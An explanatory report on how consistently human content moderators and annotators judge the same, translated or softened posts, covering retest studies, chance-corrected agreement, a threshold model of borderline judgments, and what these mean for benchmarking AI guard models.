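# How consistently human content moderators judge reworded content, and what that implies for AI monitors

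## What it means for a judgment of harm to be consistent

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments, images and videos may stay on an online platform. A moderator is a person who makes those decisions under the rules of a platform or a community. An annotator labels content as harmful or harmless for a research project or to train a model, and usually has no say over what appears online. A guard model is an AI model that automatically labels users' posts, or messages to and from another AI system such as a chatbot, as safe or unsafe.

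People and models often work in one pipeline. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), from a large technology company, describes a system in which human labellers decide whether posts break a policy against bullying. The company uses their labels to remove posts and to train a machine-learning model, which then picks out suspicious posts for human review and removes the most obvious violations automatically. In the scheme described in *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022), a model estimates the probability that each reported post is harmful. The platform filters the post automatically if that probability passes a threshold, and otherwise sends it to a moderator.

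AI is doing a growing share of content moderation. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026, and *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports a similar shift at TikTok. According to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing its rules, but its employees complain that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English.

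Counting mistakes requires a right answer, and for harmful content the right answer is itself somebody's judgment. Yang, Smart and Theron (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, describe audits that check moderation decisions against the agreed policy, and they worry about subjective judgment by auditors as well as reviewers. If an auditor would judge the same post differently next week, or would have judged it differently had it been worded another way, then some of an AI monitor's apparent errors come from the auditor's inconsistency.

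### Five ways of asking again

People use "consistent" to mean at least five things, and a judge can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose an annotator labels a comment under a news story, "People from that town are all thieves", as harmful.

The simplest way to test an annotator's consistency is to show them the same comment a month later and ask the same question. Since the text and the task haven't changed, neither can explain a different label. The rate at which one person repeats their own labels is called intra-annotator agreement. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) follows the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff in distinguishing stability (whether one person repeats their own labels), reproducibility (whether different people agree) and accuracy (whether labels match a given standard), and adds that poor stability damages the other two. Retesting takes time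 and money, and annotators who get tired or distracted may relax their standards on the second round. If the gap is short, they may also just remember their first answers.

Consistency on repeated items can also be measured in language models. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) runs one prompt on the same items repeatedly, typically 30 times, and treats each run as a separate rater. A guard model with sampling randomness turned off will usually pass such a test easily, but that is very little evidence of how it handles a change of wording.

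Rephrasing consistency is a separate test. It means giving the same verdict to the original comment and a reworded version, such as "Everyone who comes from that town steals". The test only works if the two versions say the same thing, which somebody has to decide first. Replacing a slur with a neutral name, for example, keeps the factual claim but may remove much of the insult. A different verdict may therefore be due to either an inconsistent judge or a poor paraphrase.

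A researcher can also keep the comment the same and change the task, by asking whether the comment is "offensive" instead of "hateful", offering a third answer, or showing it in a batch with other comments. Any resulting differences in judgment come from the task design, and they can shift labels across a whole dataset.

When context is added, an annotator may be right to change a verdict. Suppose the annotator learns that the writer grew up in the town and was answering a friend's joke. Those facts bear on whether the comment does any harm, and an annotator who never changed a verdict in response to such context would be ignoring evidence. The change is inconsistent only if the added information should make no difference.

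Finally, different people can label the same comment. Inter-annotator agreement, the rate at which they give the same label, is the figure most often reported for datasets. Differences of opinion and careless mistakes both lower this rate, so it can't be used on its own to tell them apart.

The rate at which a guard model changes its verdict on reworded text is not comparable to the rate at which two moderators disagree. The first measures how one judge responds to different wordings, while the second measures how different judges respond to the same wording.

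### Labelling by rule and labelling by personal view

Whether two people should agree depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting them. Under the prescriptive paradigm, annotators apply one written rule and set their own opinions aside. A platform needs such labels if it wants a model to enforce its content policy. Under the descriptive paradigm, annotators give their personal views, and the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey.

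When annotators apply a written rule, disagreement shows that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate, but when they are surveyed for their own views, it may be a difference of opinion. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that researchers should keep such variation in their data instead of removing it by majority vote, and reserves the word "error" for things like slips of attention.

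Röttger and colleagues tested how much instructions affect agreement. They randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult. A control group answered the criteria question with only a short definition. Average agreement was 73.9% in the personal-view group, 93.7% in the group with guidelines, and 72.5% in the control group. The higher agreement therefore came from the detail in the guidelines, since annotators with only a short definition agreed about as often as those giving their personal views.

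Making guidelines more detailed also has limits. Facebook's guidelines for moderators were 300 pages long when a whistleblower shared them in 2021, but Röttger and colleagues expect any guidelines to leave gaps that annotators fill with their own judgment.

Both kinds of label should be repeatable. Applying an unchanged rule to the same post should produce the same verdict each time. A personal view should also stay the same from one week to the next. If it does not, the label records a passing mood rather than the opinion the survey was meant to measure. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, allow some exceptions, such as studies that track changing attitudes, or long gaps during which an event like #MeToo shifts a whole population's values.

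Abercrombie and colleagues also suggest reading the two kinds of agreement together. If people give an item the same label each time but differ from one another, they probably hold different opinions. If they agree neither with themselves nor with one another, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the labelling is poor. The scheme is sensible, but a small experiment of theirs failed to confirm it. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, but these categories did not explain the agreement rates, and the researchers found it hard to agree on them.

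### Agreement corrected for chance

Raw percentages flatter raters, because two people who guessed would still match some of the time. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for that. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

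In one study of hate speech, annotators repeated their own label on 74.5% of posts. Suppose they called half of the posts hateful each time. Two people labelling half of the posts hateful at random would both say "hateful" on a quarter of the posts and both say "not hateful" on another quarter, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.745 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.49, which is about halfway between guessing (0) and perfect repetition (1).

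That result depends heavily on prevalence, the share of items that the raters label as harmful. If they called only a fifth of the posts hateful, chance agreement would be 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and the same 74.5% would give a kappa of 0.20. Röttger and colleagues' personal-view group had similar figures, with 73.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.20. The group with guidelines reached a kappa of 0.78.

Percent agreement and kappa can differ greatly when a harm is rare. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), a study of posts from Myanmar, gives the example of 100 posts of which one is hate speech. One annotator finds it and the other labels all 100 as harmless. They agree on 99% of the posts, but their kappa is exactly 0. Both numbers are correct, because the annotators agreed on the 99 easy posts but not on the only case of hate speech.

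Uebersax (1987), in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, made the same complaint about psychiatric diagnosis. If diagnosticians correctly recognise 80% of the patients who have a disorder and 80% of those who do not, their kappa is 0.36 when half the patients have the disorder and 0.17 when a tenth do, although the diagnosticians are equally accurate in both cases. Uebersax concluded that kappas from samples with different base rates may not be comparable, and that many different ways of deciding can produce the same kappa. A moderation study that reports only a kappa is therefore hard to use. If it also reports the raw percentage agreement and the prevalence, readers can at least work out how the correction for chance affected the result.

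### Why borderline items flip

Agreement figures do not explain why anyone changes their mind about an unchanged post. The standard explanation comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s and first applied to problems such as reading radar signals. In its simplest form, each item has some true level of harm, and each reading of it adds a random error:

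judged harm = true harm + noise

The rater labels the item harmful if its judged harm is above a decision threshold. *Fairness On The Ground* applies the theory to people who label bullying. In this model, a labeller builds up evidence for and against a violation while reading, and reports a violation if the total passes the threshold. The model describes labellers' behaviour and does not require that they could state their threshold as a number.

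If the noise follows a bell curve, an item 0.4 of the noise's standard deviations above the line gets the label "harmful" on about 66% of readings. The chance that two separate readings give different labels is 2 × 0.66 × 0.34, or about 45%, close to the 50% for two coin tosses. An item 2 standard deviations above the line gets the label "harmful" on about 98% of readings, and two readings differ only about 4% of the time. The rater is equally noisy in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the item's distance from the line.

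A rater's flip rate therefore depends on the material. Researchers will find a lot of self-contradiction in contested posts and very little in everyday traffic, most of which is far from the line between harmful and harmless. Comparing a person with a guard model requires using the same items for both, or at least items of similar difficulty.

Verdicts can also change because the line moves. Stricter instructions or a differently worded question might raise it by one unit, so that the item that was 0.4 above the line is now 0.6 below it. Its chance of being labeled "harmful" then drops from 66% to 27%. Noise changes the labels of borderline items in both directions, while a raised line changes many "harmful" labels to "harmless" and few the other way. A flip rate alone doesn't show the direction of the changes, so it can't distinguish noise from a moved line.

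The right threshold for acting on a post depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Fairness On The Ground* shows that if missing a harmful item is c times as bad as removing a harmless one, the best policy is to act whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + c). With c = 4, the threshold is 20%. If a wrongful removal is ten times as bad as a miss, it is 91%. Two platforms with identical reviewers could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same post and both be consistent. Changing the threshold does not help, however, when a judge cannot recognize the harm. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) scored image moderation systems at two harm thresholds and found that they failed almost completely to detect stereotypes at either.

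The model simplifies a good deal, and its most questionable assumption is that the noise is random. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment does in the story, then repeat the task months later. The reader cut the texts in much the same places but named the segments differently. The sequence of labels was much the same, but offset by one step. This is one reader on a task far from moderation, so I would not give it much weight, but the second reading did differ from the first in a systematic way.

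### Two readings, or ten paraphrases

The threshold model describes single items. Two formulas relate it to the rates that studies report, and both assume independence.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, start from what they call a person's primary label, the answer that the person would give most often over many readings of the same item. Let p be the chance that any one reading departs from it. With two possible labels, a pair of readings matches if both give the primary label, with probability (1 − p)², or if both depart from it, with probability p². In all other cases they clash, so

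chance that two readings disagree = 2p(1 − p)

With p = 0.15, this gives a disagreement rate of 25.5%, the complement of the 74.5% agreement in the kappa example. So an annotator who contradicts an earlier label on a quarter of posts is giving an untypical answer only about one time in seven, because either of the two labels being compared can be the untypical one.

The formula requires that an annotator's first reading not influence the second. Gordon and colleagues imagine an annotator who labels attentively and doesn't remember earlier answers. Real annotators may remember, and when they do, they contradict themselves less often than they would if they judged the content afresh.

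It also matters whether p is the same for every item, and the threshold model implies that it is not. Uebersax gives an example with two raters. If every positive case has a 0.7 chance of a positive verdict, both raters will say yes with probability 0.49. If half the cases have a 0.5 chance and the other half 0.9, the average is still 0.7, but the probability of two yeses rises to 0.53 and the chance of disagreement falls from 42% to 34%. So when hard items cause most of the contradictions, estimating p from the observed contradictions gives too low a value. Gordon and colleagues partly correct for this by grouping items according to how much annotators disagree about them and estimating p separately for each group.

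If each person has a fixed chance of calling each post hateful, and all readings are independent, then people on average agree with themselves at least as often as they agree with one another, because disagreement between people reflects differences of opinion as well as noise. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, annotators with detailed guidelines agreed with each other 93.7% of the time, so they should repeat their own labels at least that often. This prediction is untested because no annotator was asked to label the same post twice.

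Tests of guard models often use several paraphrases of each item and count the item as flipped if any one of them changes the verdict. The share of items that flip is the label flip rate. If each paraphrase has a chance q of changing the verdict, independently of the others, then over n paraphrases

chance of at least one flip = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a model changes its answer on only one paraphrase in twenty (q = 5%) and each item has ten paraphrases (n = 10), its label flip rate is 40%, which can look alarming.

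Independence is a stronger assumption here than it was for two readings. The label flip rate would be 5% if the same 5% of items flipped on every paraphrase and the rest never did, but 50% if no item flipped more than once. The threshold model suggests that flips will cluster on borderline items. If one item in ten is borderline and flips on half of its paraphrases, while the others never flip, the average q is still 5%, but the label flip rate is only about 10%.

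Comparisons between people and models can also be unfair if one gets more attempts than the other. The annotator with p = 0.15 contradicts an earlier label 25.5% of the time when asked once more. If asked ten more times about the same post, with no memory of it, the annotator would contradict that first label at least once with a probability of about 83%. (The paraphrase formula with q = 25.5% gives 95%, which is too high because all ten comparisons share one first reading.) A model with a label flip rate of 40% over ten paraphrases may therefore be steadier than a person with a retest figure of 25.5%.

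## The same people label the same posts weeks later

For *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (2023), Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran recruited 30 native German speakers fluent in English through Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. Each person read 96 online posts, half in English and half in German, on subjects such as Black Lives Matter and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and labelled each one hateful or not hateful. The instructions gave a one-sentence definition and an example of each kind, and otherwise left the judgment to the annotators. Two to eight weeks later, the same people labelled the same posts again and repeated 74.5% of their original labels.

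Twenty-eight people finished both rounds. The researchers report results for the 22 who also correctly labeled all the unmistakably hateful posts mixed in as attention checks. These 22 agreed with one another on 64.2% of posts and with their own earlier labels on 74.5% (a kappa of 0.49).

Individual annotators repeated between 20% and 91.6% of their labels. The lowest figure is strange, because someone tossing a coin would still repeat about half, so this annotator must have changed in some systematic way. A large shift in their threshold for calling a post hateful would explain the figure better than mixing up the two answers in one round, which would have led to wrong answers on the attention checks. Someone who called nearly everything hateful in one round, and only the most blatant posts in the other, would pass the checks both times and contradict most of their earlier labels. Without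 the annotator at 20%, the average would be about 77%.

The average is uncertain because there were so few annotators and they varied so much, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68% to 81%. This rules out near-perfect repetition, which researchers implicitly assume when they collect each label only once, but the typical figure could be either 70% or 80%. Self-agreement didn't decline further between two weeks and eight, but that comparison included too few people to show much about the effect of time. The researchers also checked whether features such as a post's length, quotations, offensive words or names of groups made its label unstable. None had a strong effect, but 96 posts are probably too few to reveal one.

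### Posts that came back in another language

Each annotator saw half of the posts again in the language of the first round and half in the other language. The translations came from an existing dataset, whose expert translators had tried to preserve how abusive each post was. The experiment therefore also tests the effect of rewording, in a case where every word changes but the meaning stays as close as a careful translator can keep it.

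The researchers expected the switch to make people less consistent, because earlier studies had found that people judge moral dilemmas differently in a second language and feel its swear words less strongly. But annotators repeated 76.9% of their labels when the language changed and 72.3% when it did not. The direction of the switch made little difference (77.2% from English to German and 76.6% from German to English). Eight of the 22 annotators were more consistent when the language stayed the same.

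It would be surprising if translation made people more consistent, and the gap is small enough to be due to chance. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran treat the language switch as a property of the post, which suggests that the same half of the posts switched language for everybody. The two percentages would then come from different posts, and one half may have been easier to label consistently. In a later experiment on offensive language, self-agreement varied between posts with a standard deviation of about 15 points. If it varied as much here, the 4.6-point gap has a margin of error of about six points either way. Translation could then have raised consistency by as much as ten points or lowered it by one or two, so a large loss is unlikely.

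These annotators contradicted themselves on 23% of the translated posts and 28% of the posts whose wording had not changed, so the translation may have contributed nothing. Any test that shows people reworded posts therefore needs a comparison group that sees the original text twice. Without one, researchers will attribute ordinary noise to the rewording. A guard model with sampling randomness turned off hardly needs this comparison, because when it changes its label on a reworded post, the change comes from the wording.

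Translation is a gentle kind of rewording, however. A paraphrase that softens an insult changes exactly what these translators tried to keep.

### Why a majority of 22 still changed its verdict

The annotators' majority vote was more consistent than most of the individual annotators. It was the same in both rounds for 88.4% of the posts (kappa = 0.77) and changed for about 11 posts.

Individual noise alone would produce far fewer reversals. Suppose that all 22 annotators shared one answer to each post, and that each independently strayed from it 15% of the time, the rate that the two-reading formula gives for 74.5% self-agreement. At least 11 of them would have to stray on the same post to remove the majority, which has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of happening in each round. Between the two rounds, the majority would change on about one post in 4,000, even if every tie counted as a change.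 A set of 96 posts would almost certainly have no reversals.

The assumption of a shared answer also fails a simpler check. Two different annotators agreed with each other ten percentage points less often than one annotator agreed with themselves, but the two rates would be equal if the assumption held.

Many posts must therefore have split the annotators. Suppose 12 of them lean towards "hateful" on a post and 10 towards "not hateful", and each labels against their own view 15% of the time. The majority label would then change between rounds about 45% of the time, compared with about 20% for a 14-to-8 split. Producing 11 reversals would take 12-to-10 splits on about a quarter of the 96 posts, or 14-to-8 splits on more than half. Posts on which most annotators had no settled view would also produce reversals, and the majority votes alone don't show which explanation is right.

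Adding more annotators does little to make labels for such posts more repeatable. If three people shared one answer for each post and each departed from it 15% of the time, their majority label would change between rounds on about 11% of posts. The majority label of these 22 annotators was no more repeatable than that. It also matched the dataset's original labels on only 71.7% of posts, although the two people who made those labels had reported almost perfect agreement.

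### Posts chosen because people had disagreed

A second retest gave nearly the same figure for self-agreement. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues asked people in the United States to do four labelling tasks twice, two weeks apart, and 16 of them finished everything. The annotators repeated 74.2% of their labels overall:

| Task | Agreement with oneself | Agreement between people |
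|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% |

People judged offensiveness slightly more consistently than whether one sentence follows from another, which researchers tend to treat as a more objective question. The average kappa across items was only 0.27 for offensive language, compared with 0.49 for the bilingual annotators, so two almost identical percentages again correspond to very different kappas.

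These percentages do not apply to ordinary posts, because for each task the researchers picked 50 items on which earlier annotators had strongly disagreed. In the threshold model, such items tend to lie close to the threshold, where one person's verdict is also most likely to change.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on a different moral question in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, participants saw the same six pairs of patients twice per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Almost everyone agreed on three of the pairs, while the other three were controversial. The 52 people in the analysis gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on the uncontroversial pairs, but only 86% to 88% on the controversial ones.

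As the formula for two readings shows, a person gives two conflicting answers more often than they depart from their usual answer on a single reading. Allowing for differences between people, someone who judged a controversial pair twice would contradict themselves about one time in five, compared with once or twice in a hundred for an uncontroversial pair. The people and the task were the same, so the choice of cases alone made contradictions at least ten times as common.

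Something similar probably holds for offensive posts. Suppose one post in five is contested, and annotators contradict themselves on 25.6% of those posts and 2% of the rest. They would then repeat about 93% of their labels overall, so the 74.4% from the selected posts is compatible with a rate above 90% for everyday traffic.

Choosing items that annotators disagreed on can also select scores that were unusually high or low by chance. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. The further apart the original scores had been, the more each annotator's own score changed. Some of that change is expected, because a wide gap often includes a score that was extreme by chance, and a second score tends to be less extreme. Abercrombie and colleagues avoided this problem by using new annotators for both rounds, so chance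 variation in the original labels could not have lowered the new annotators' self-agreement.

The researchers then combined the two kinds of agreement into what they call the reliability-stability matrix. It sorts items into four groups, shown here with the share of the 50 offensive-language items that fell into each:

| | Different people disagree | Different people agree |
|---|---|---|
| **People repeat their own labels** | Differing opinions (18%) | Straightforward item (38%) |
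| **People change their own labels** | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor labelling (30%) | Systematic errors or changed values (14%) |

The bottom right group should be nearly empty, since people who keep changing their own labels can hardly agree reliably with one another. But 14% of the items landed there, which suggests that chance decided many of the placements. With 16 annotators, the self-agreement rate for a single item has a standard error of about 11 points, and sampling error alone could account for about half of the variance between the offensive-language items.

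This may be one reason the attempt to validate the matrix failed. The agreement rates had no significant relation (p = 0.26) to the categories two researchers had assigned to the items. The two researchers also agreed little with each other on those categories, with a kappa of 0.26 for the offensive-language items and 0.02 for the items about whether an expression refers to something. Labels from 16 people are not enough evidence to justify using the matrix to sort individual posts.

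### Carelessness, memory and training

Several findings suggest that inattention among paid online workers is not the main cause of these self-contradictions, although Abercrombie and colleagues accept that it may account for some of them. In the bilingual experiment, agreement rates were much the same whether or not the researchers included people who had failed attention checks. In the four-task experiment, every annotator repeated between 67.5% and 81.5% of their labels, so a few careless people can't have pulled down the average.

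A hate speech dataset gives a rough measure of how often people slip. For *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), crowd workers first marked whether a tweet demeaned people or incited violence, and against which group, and then gave an overall verdict. The verdict was consistent with their earlier answers 94.5% of the time. If the other 5.5% were all careless verdicts, and people were equally careless on two separate occasions, slips alone would make their verdicts disagree about 10% of the time, well below the 25% in the retests.

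The kidney experiment gives more direct evidence. After each choice, a window told participants which patient they were about to give the kidney to and let them go back. They went back in fewer than 2% of cases. Boerstler and colleagues also found that people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 11 to 14 seconds on the three controversial pairs, against 9 to 10 seconds for their usual answers. People who were clicking without thinking would not slow down on those answers in particular. Close calls explain the pattern better, because the more nearly equal two patients were by a person's own apparent priorities, the less stable that person's choice was.

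Retesting annotators after a short gap is likely to make them look more consistent than they are, because they may still remember their first answers. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people became less consistent as the gap grew. In one, people matched words between languages, and in the other, they rated the sentiment of words and phrases.

Trained annotators repeat their own labels more consistently. For *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021), eight gender studies students labelled messages that people had sent to chatbots. The researchers refined the guidelines over three rounds and discussed difficult examples with the students. When the students relabelled a tenth of the data, the kappa between their first and second labels was 0.89 for whether a message was abusive. About a fifth of all labels in the collection were "abusive", and at that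 prevalence a kappa of 0.89 corresponds to repeating about 96% of labels.

A much larger retest falls in between. Evkoski, Pelicon and colleagues (2021), in *Retweet communities reveal the main sources of hate speech*, had ten trained annotators label 60,000 Slovenian tweets as acceptable, inappropriate, offensive or violent. Each tweet received two labels, and for about a tenth of them both came from the same person. The annotators agreed with themselves on 88% of those 5,981 tweets, while different annotators agreed with each other 79% of the time.

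| Retest | Annotators | Material | Agreement with oneself | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran | 22 crowd workers | 96 posts in English and German | 74.5% | 64.2% |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | 16 crowd workers | 50 posts chosen for disagreement | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Evkoski and colleagues | 10 trained annotators | 5,981 Slovenian tweets labelled twice by one person | 88% | 79% |
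| Cercas Curry and colleagues | 8 trained students | A tenth of the chatbot messages | about 96% (kappa 0.89) | 84.4% |

The last figure comes from *STABLEVAL* (2026), which reports agreement between pairs of annotators on 2,894 of the chatbot messages. Training is not the only difference between the studies. Many of these chatbot messages were easy, since all of a message's annotators gave it the same label 78.4% of the time. Cercas Curry and colleagues also do not report a gap between the two labellings, so memory may have helped. The Slovenian annotators judged a broad sample of tweets, most of them acceptable, while half of the crowd workers' tests used posts that the researchers had picked for being contested. Giving trained and untrained people the same posts after the same gap could show how much training contributes, but none of these studies did that.

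The table also shows how much of the disagreement between people could come from each person's own inconsistency. If repeated readings are independent, people who held the same opinions would still disagree with one another as often as they contradict themselves. The bilingual annotators contradicted themselves on 25.5% of posts and one another on 35.8%, so inconsistency could account for about 70% of their disagreement. For the Slovenian annotators, the share is a little under 60%. A researcher who treats every disagreement in such a dataset as a difference of opinion will overestimate how much opinions differ.

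Some judgments do reflect steady differences between labellers. The students in Cercas Curry and colleagues' study also labelled whether abuse was explicit or implicit. They were fairly consistent with themselves on this question (kappa 0.72) but agreed poorly with one another (0.26 on a similar scale). The students apparently had stable but different ideas of what counts as implicit abuse.

People who know the categories well can still label inconsistently. In Shvets's study of Sumerian myths, the expert reader had invented the labelling scheme, yet agreed with their own earlier labels at a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.29 when rereading between five weeks and ten months apart. The reader chose among seven category names without definitions, so this result is weak evidence about moderators who apply a detailed rule. The reader's changes were not concentrated in a few difficult passages, but the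 pattern seems different for hateful posts. In the bilingual experiment, people often contradicted themselves on the same posts they disagreed about with others, and the two kinds of agreement had a correlation of 0.62.

Better evidence is scarce because researchers rarely ask the same person to label the same item twice. In September 2022, Abercrombie and colleagues searched the Anthology of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main archive of research on language processing. Of its more than 80,000 papers, 56 (less than 0.07%) reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. The share among relevant papers must be higher, because many of the others involve no human labelling. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation, and only the chatbot study was about abusive language. Fifteen did not give enough information to work out how much time passed between labellings,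 and most of the rest repeated items within a single session, when annotators best remember their first answers.

### Second thoughts about moral dilemmas

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren describes a psychology study published with Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in 2022. Participants read dilemmas in which somebody could sacrifice a few people to save others, and rated how far that person should or should not act. About a week later, they rated the same dilemmas again. The correlation between the first two sets of ratings was 0.66. On average, 49% of ratings shifted at least slightly, but only 14% of judgments changed from one verdict to another.

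The threshold model explains the difference between 49% and 14%. A rating can change a lot without crossing the line between "should" and "should not", so a two-way label misses most of the movement. How often verdicts change also depends on where the line falls. If the ratings followed a bell curve with the line in the middle, a correlation of 0.66 would mean that about 27% of verdicts flip, close to the figure for contested posts. The lower rate of 14% therefore doesn't show that people hold firmer views on moral dilemmas than on hateful posts.

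Most of the changes in participants' answers look like noise around a fairly stable opinion. Rehren found little sign that participants changed their answers because they had thought the dilemmas through. The changes tended not to last when participants judged the dilemmas a third time. People who scored higher on tests of reflective or open-minded thinking were no more or less likely to change their ratings, and participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about a dilemma accounted for only a small share of the changes. Greater confidence the second time did not explain the changes either.

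Some people do seem to change how they decide. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people over three to five sessions each. Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when a pair involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how much weight they gave to factors such as years on the waiting list or number of children.

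The most consistent participants gradually relied more on the factor that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they believed, or they may have been tired and begun to ignore the other factors. The least consistent participants kept using many factors and changed the weights from session to session. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from repeated choices alone which changes are real changes of mind, and also need to ask people for their reasons.

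Either kind of change makes a person harder for an AI system to imitate. Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict each participant's choices, and one common type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent one. Errors for the least consistent group also tended to become more frequent with time since the session that supplied the training data.

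## Moderators shown a softened wording of hateful comments

In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe a tool they built to protect moderators from the strain of reading hate speech. It replaces offensive expressions with milder ones and can also hide which group a comment is about. This changes the comment's tone, whereas the retests showed annotators the same post again or a translation that kept its tone. If moderators judge the softened comments as they would the originals, a platform could spare them the worst of the language and still remove the same material.

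The researchers asked 80 people in South Korea to act as moderators for a fictional news site. Each participant read 100 comments, rated how hateful each one was from 1 to 5, and decided whether to delete it. The comments came from K-HATERS, a large dataset of Korean news comments, and its annotators had labelled 50 of them as hate speech and 50 as normal.

Twenty participants read the original comments, with the target highlighted and the offensive expression underlined. Another 20 read them with a grey box over the target. A third group of 20 saw the target but read a softened version of the offensive expression. The remaining 20 saw both changes and could click to reveal the original words.

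The language model GPT-4o wrote ten softened versions of each hateful comment, replacing only the marked expressions with euphemisms. The researchers discarded those that scored too low on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning and picked three of the rest by hand. Participants could switch between the three. In one example, translated from Korean, a commenter blames women for Korea's "downfall", which the softened version calls an "embarrassing moment". The model also reworded the normal comments, but with similar expressions instead of milder ones.

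### Milder ratings, but no fewer deletions

Participants who read softened comments found them less hateful but deleted at least as many of them:

| What participants read | Severity of hateful comments (1 to 5) | Accuracy | Hateful comments deleted | Normal comments deleted | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 3.94 | 0.79 | 62% | about 4% | 18.1 |
| Target hidden | 3.56 | 0.75 | 54% | about 4% | 18.1 |
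| Offensive wording softened | 3.66 | 0.80 | 67% | about 7% | 26.1 |
| Both changes, originals a click away | 3.58 | 0.79 | 71% | about 13% | 25.2 |

Accuracy here is the share of decisions that matched the dataset's labels. Park and colleagues do not report how many normal comments each group deleted, but it follows from the other figures. Half of the comments were hateful, so accuracy is the average of the share of hateful comments deleted and the share of normal comments kept. For the original comments, accuracy was 79% and participants deleted 62% of the hateful comments, so they kept about 96% of the normal comments and wrongly deleted about 4%.

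The fall in severity was statistically significant. Some people give high ratings to everything, so the researchers rescaled each participant's ratings of all 100 comments before comparing groups. After rescaling, hateful comments scored lower in all three groups that saw altered text than in the group that saw the originals (p = 0.001 for softened wording alone). Because the rescaling included normal comments, this means the hateful comments stood out less from the rest.

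The rise in deletions could easily be chance. Neither accuracy (p = 0.377) nor the share of hateful comments deleted (p = 0.173) differed significantly between the groups. Participants varied widely. Among those who read the originals, one deleted 5% of the hateful comments and another deleted 98%. With only 20 people per group, the rise from 62% to 67% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so softening the wording could have cut deletions of hateful comments by as much as 12 points or raised them by as much as 22. For accuracy the margin is about 7 points, so the experiment rules out a large loss but not a moderate one.

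Park and colleagues suggest that softened wording may have led participants to think harder and so catch more hate speech. These participants did take longer, about 16 seconds per comment instead of 11. But both groups shown softened wording apparently also deleted more normal comments, which more careful reading should not cause. If the increase in deletions is real, it looks more like the result of a lower threshold for deleting comments than of better judgment.

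### How severity can fall while the verdict holds

In the threshold model, softer wording changes a verdict only if it lowers the comment's judged harm below the deletion threshold. Suppose softening lowers judged harm by half a standard deviation of the noise in a reader's judgment. A comment that was 2 standard deviations above the threshold is now 1.5 above it, and its chance of deletion drops only from 98% to 93%. For a comment that was 0.4 above the threshold, the same softening cuts the chance from 66% to 46%. Moderators can therefore still delete most blatant hate speech after it has been softened considerably, even as they leave up more borderline comments.

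That can't be the whole explanation here, because many of the hateful comments were borderline for these participants. People who read the originals deleted only 62% of them. If every hateful comment had been just far enough above the line to produce that figure, softening by half a standard deviation would have cut deletions to about 42%. Deletions would have fallen less if some comments were blatant and others were well below the line, but they should still have fallen.

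Participants probably compensated for the softening because they knew about it. The researchers had explained each group's features beforehand, and in interviews, some participants described working out what the original had said. One said that a phrase like "a person with foggy mind" made the underlying insult easy to guess. Another often deleted comments after "imagining the worst-case scenario". These participants may have rated the severity of the softened text but based their decision on what they imagined the original said. In the model, this would mean that they lowered their threshold.

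A moderator who did not know a comment had been softened would have no reason to make that allowance. Neither would a guard model tested on a paraphrase, since it has no information that a harsher version exists. The steady accuracy in this experiment is therefore weak evidence that people would stay accurate when a user chooses milder words, and it can't serve as a human benchmark for guard models.

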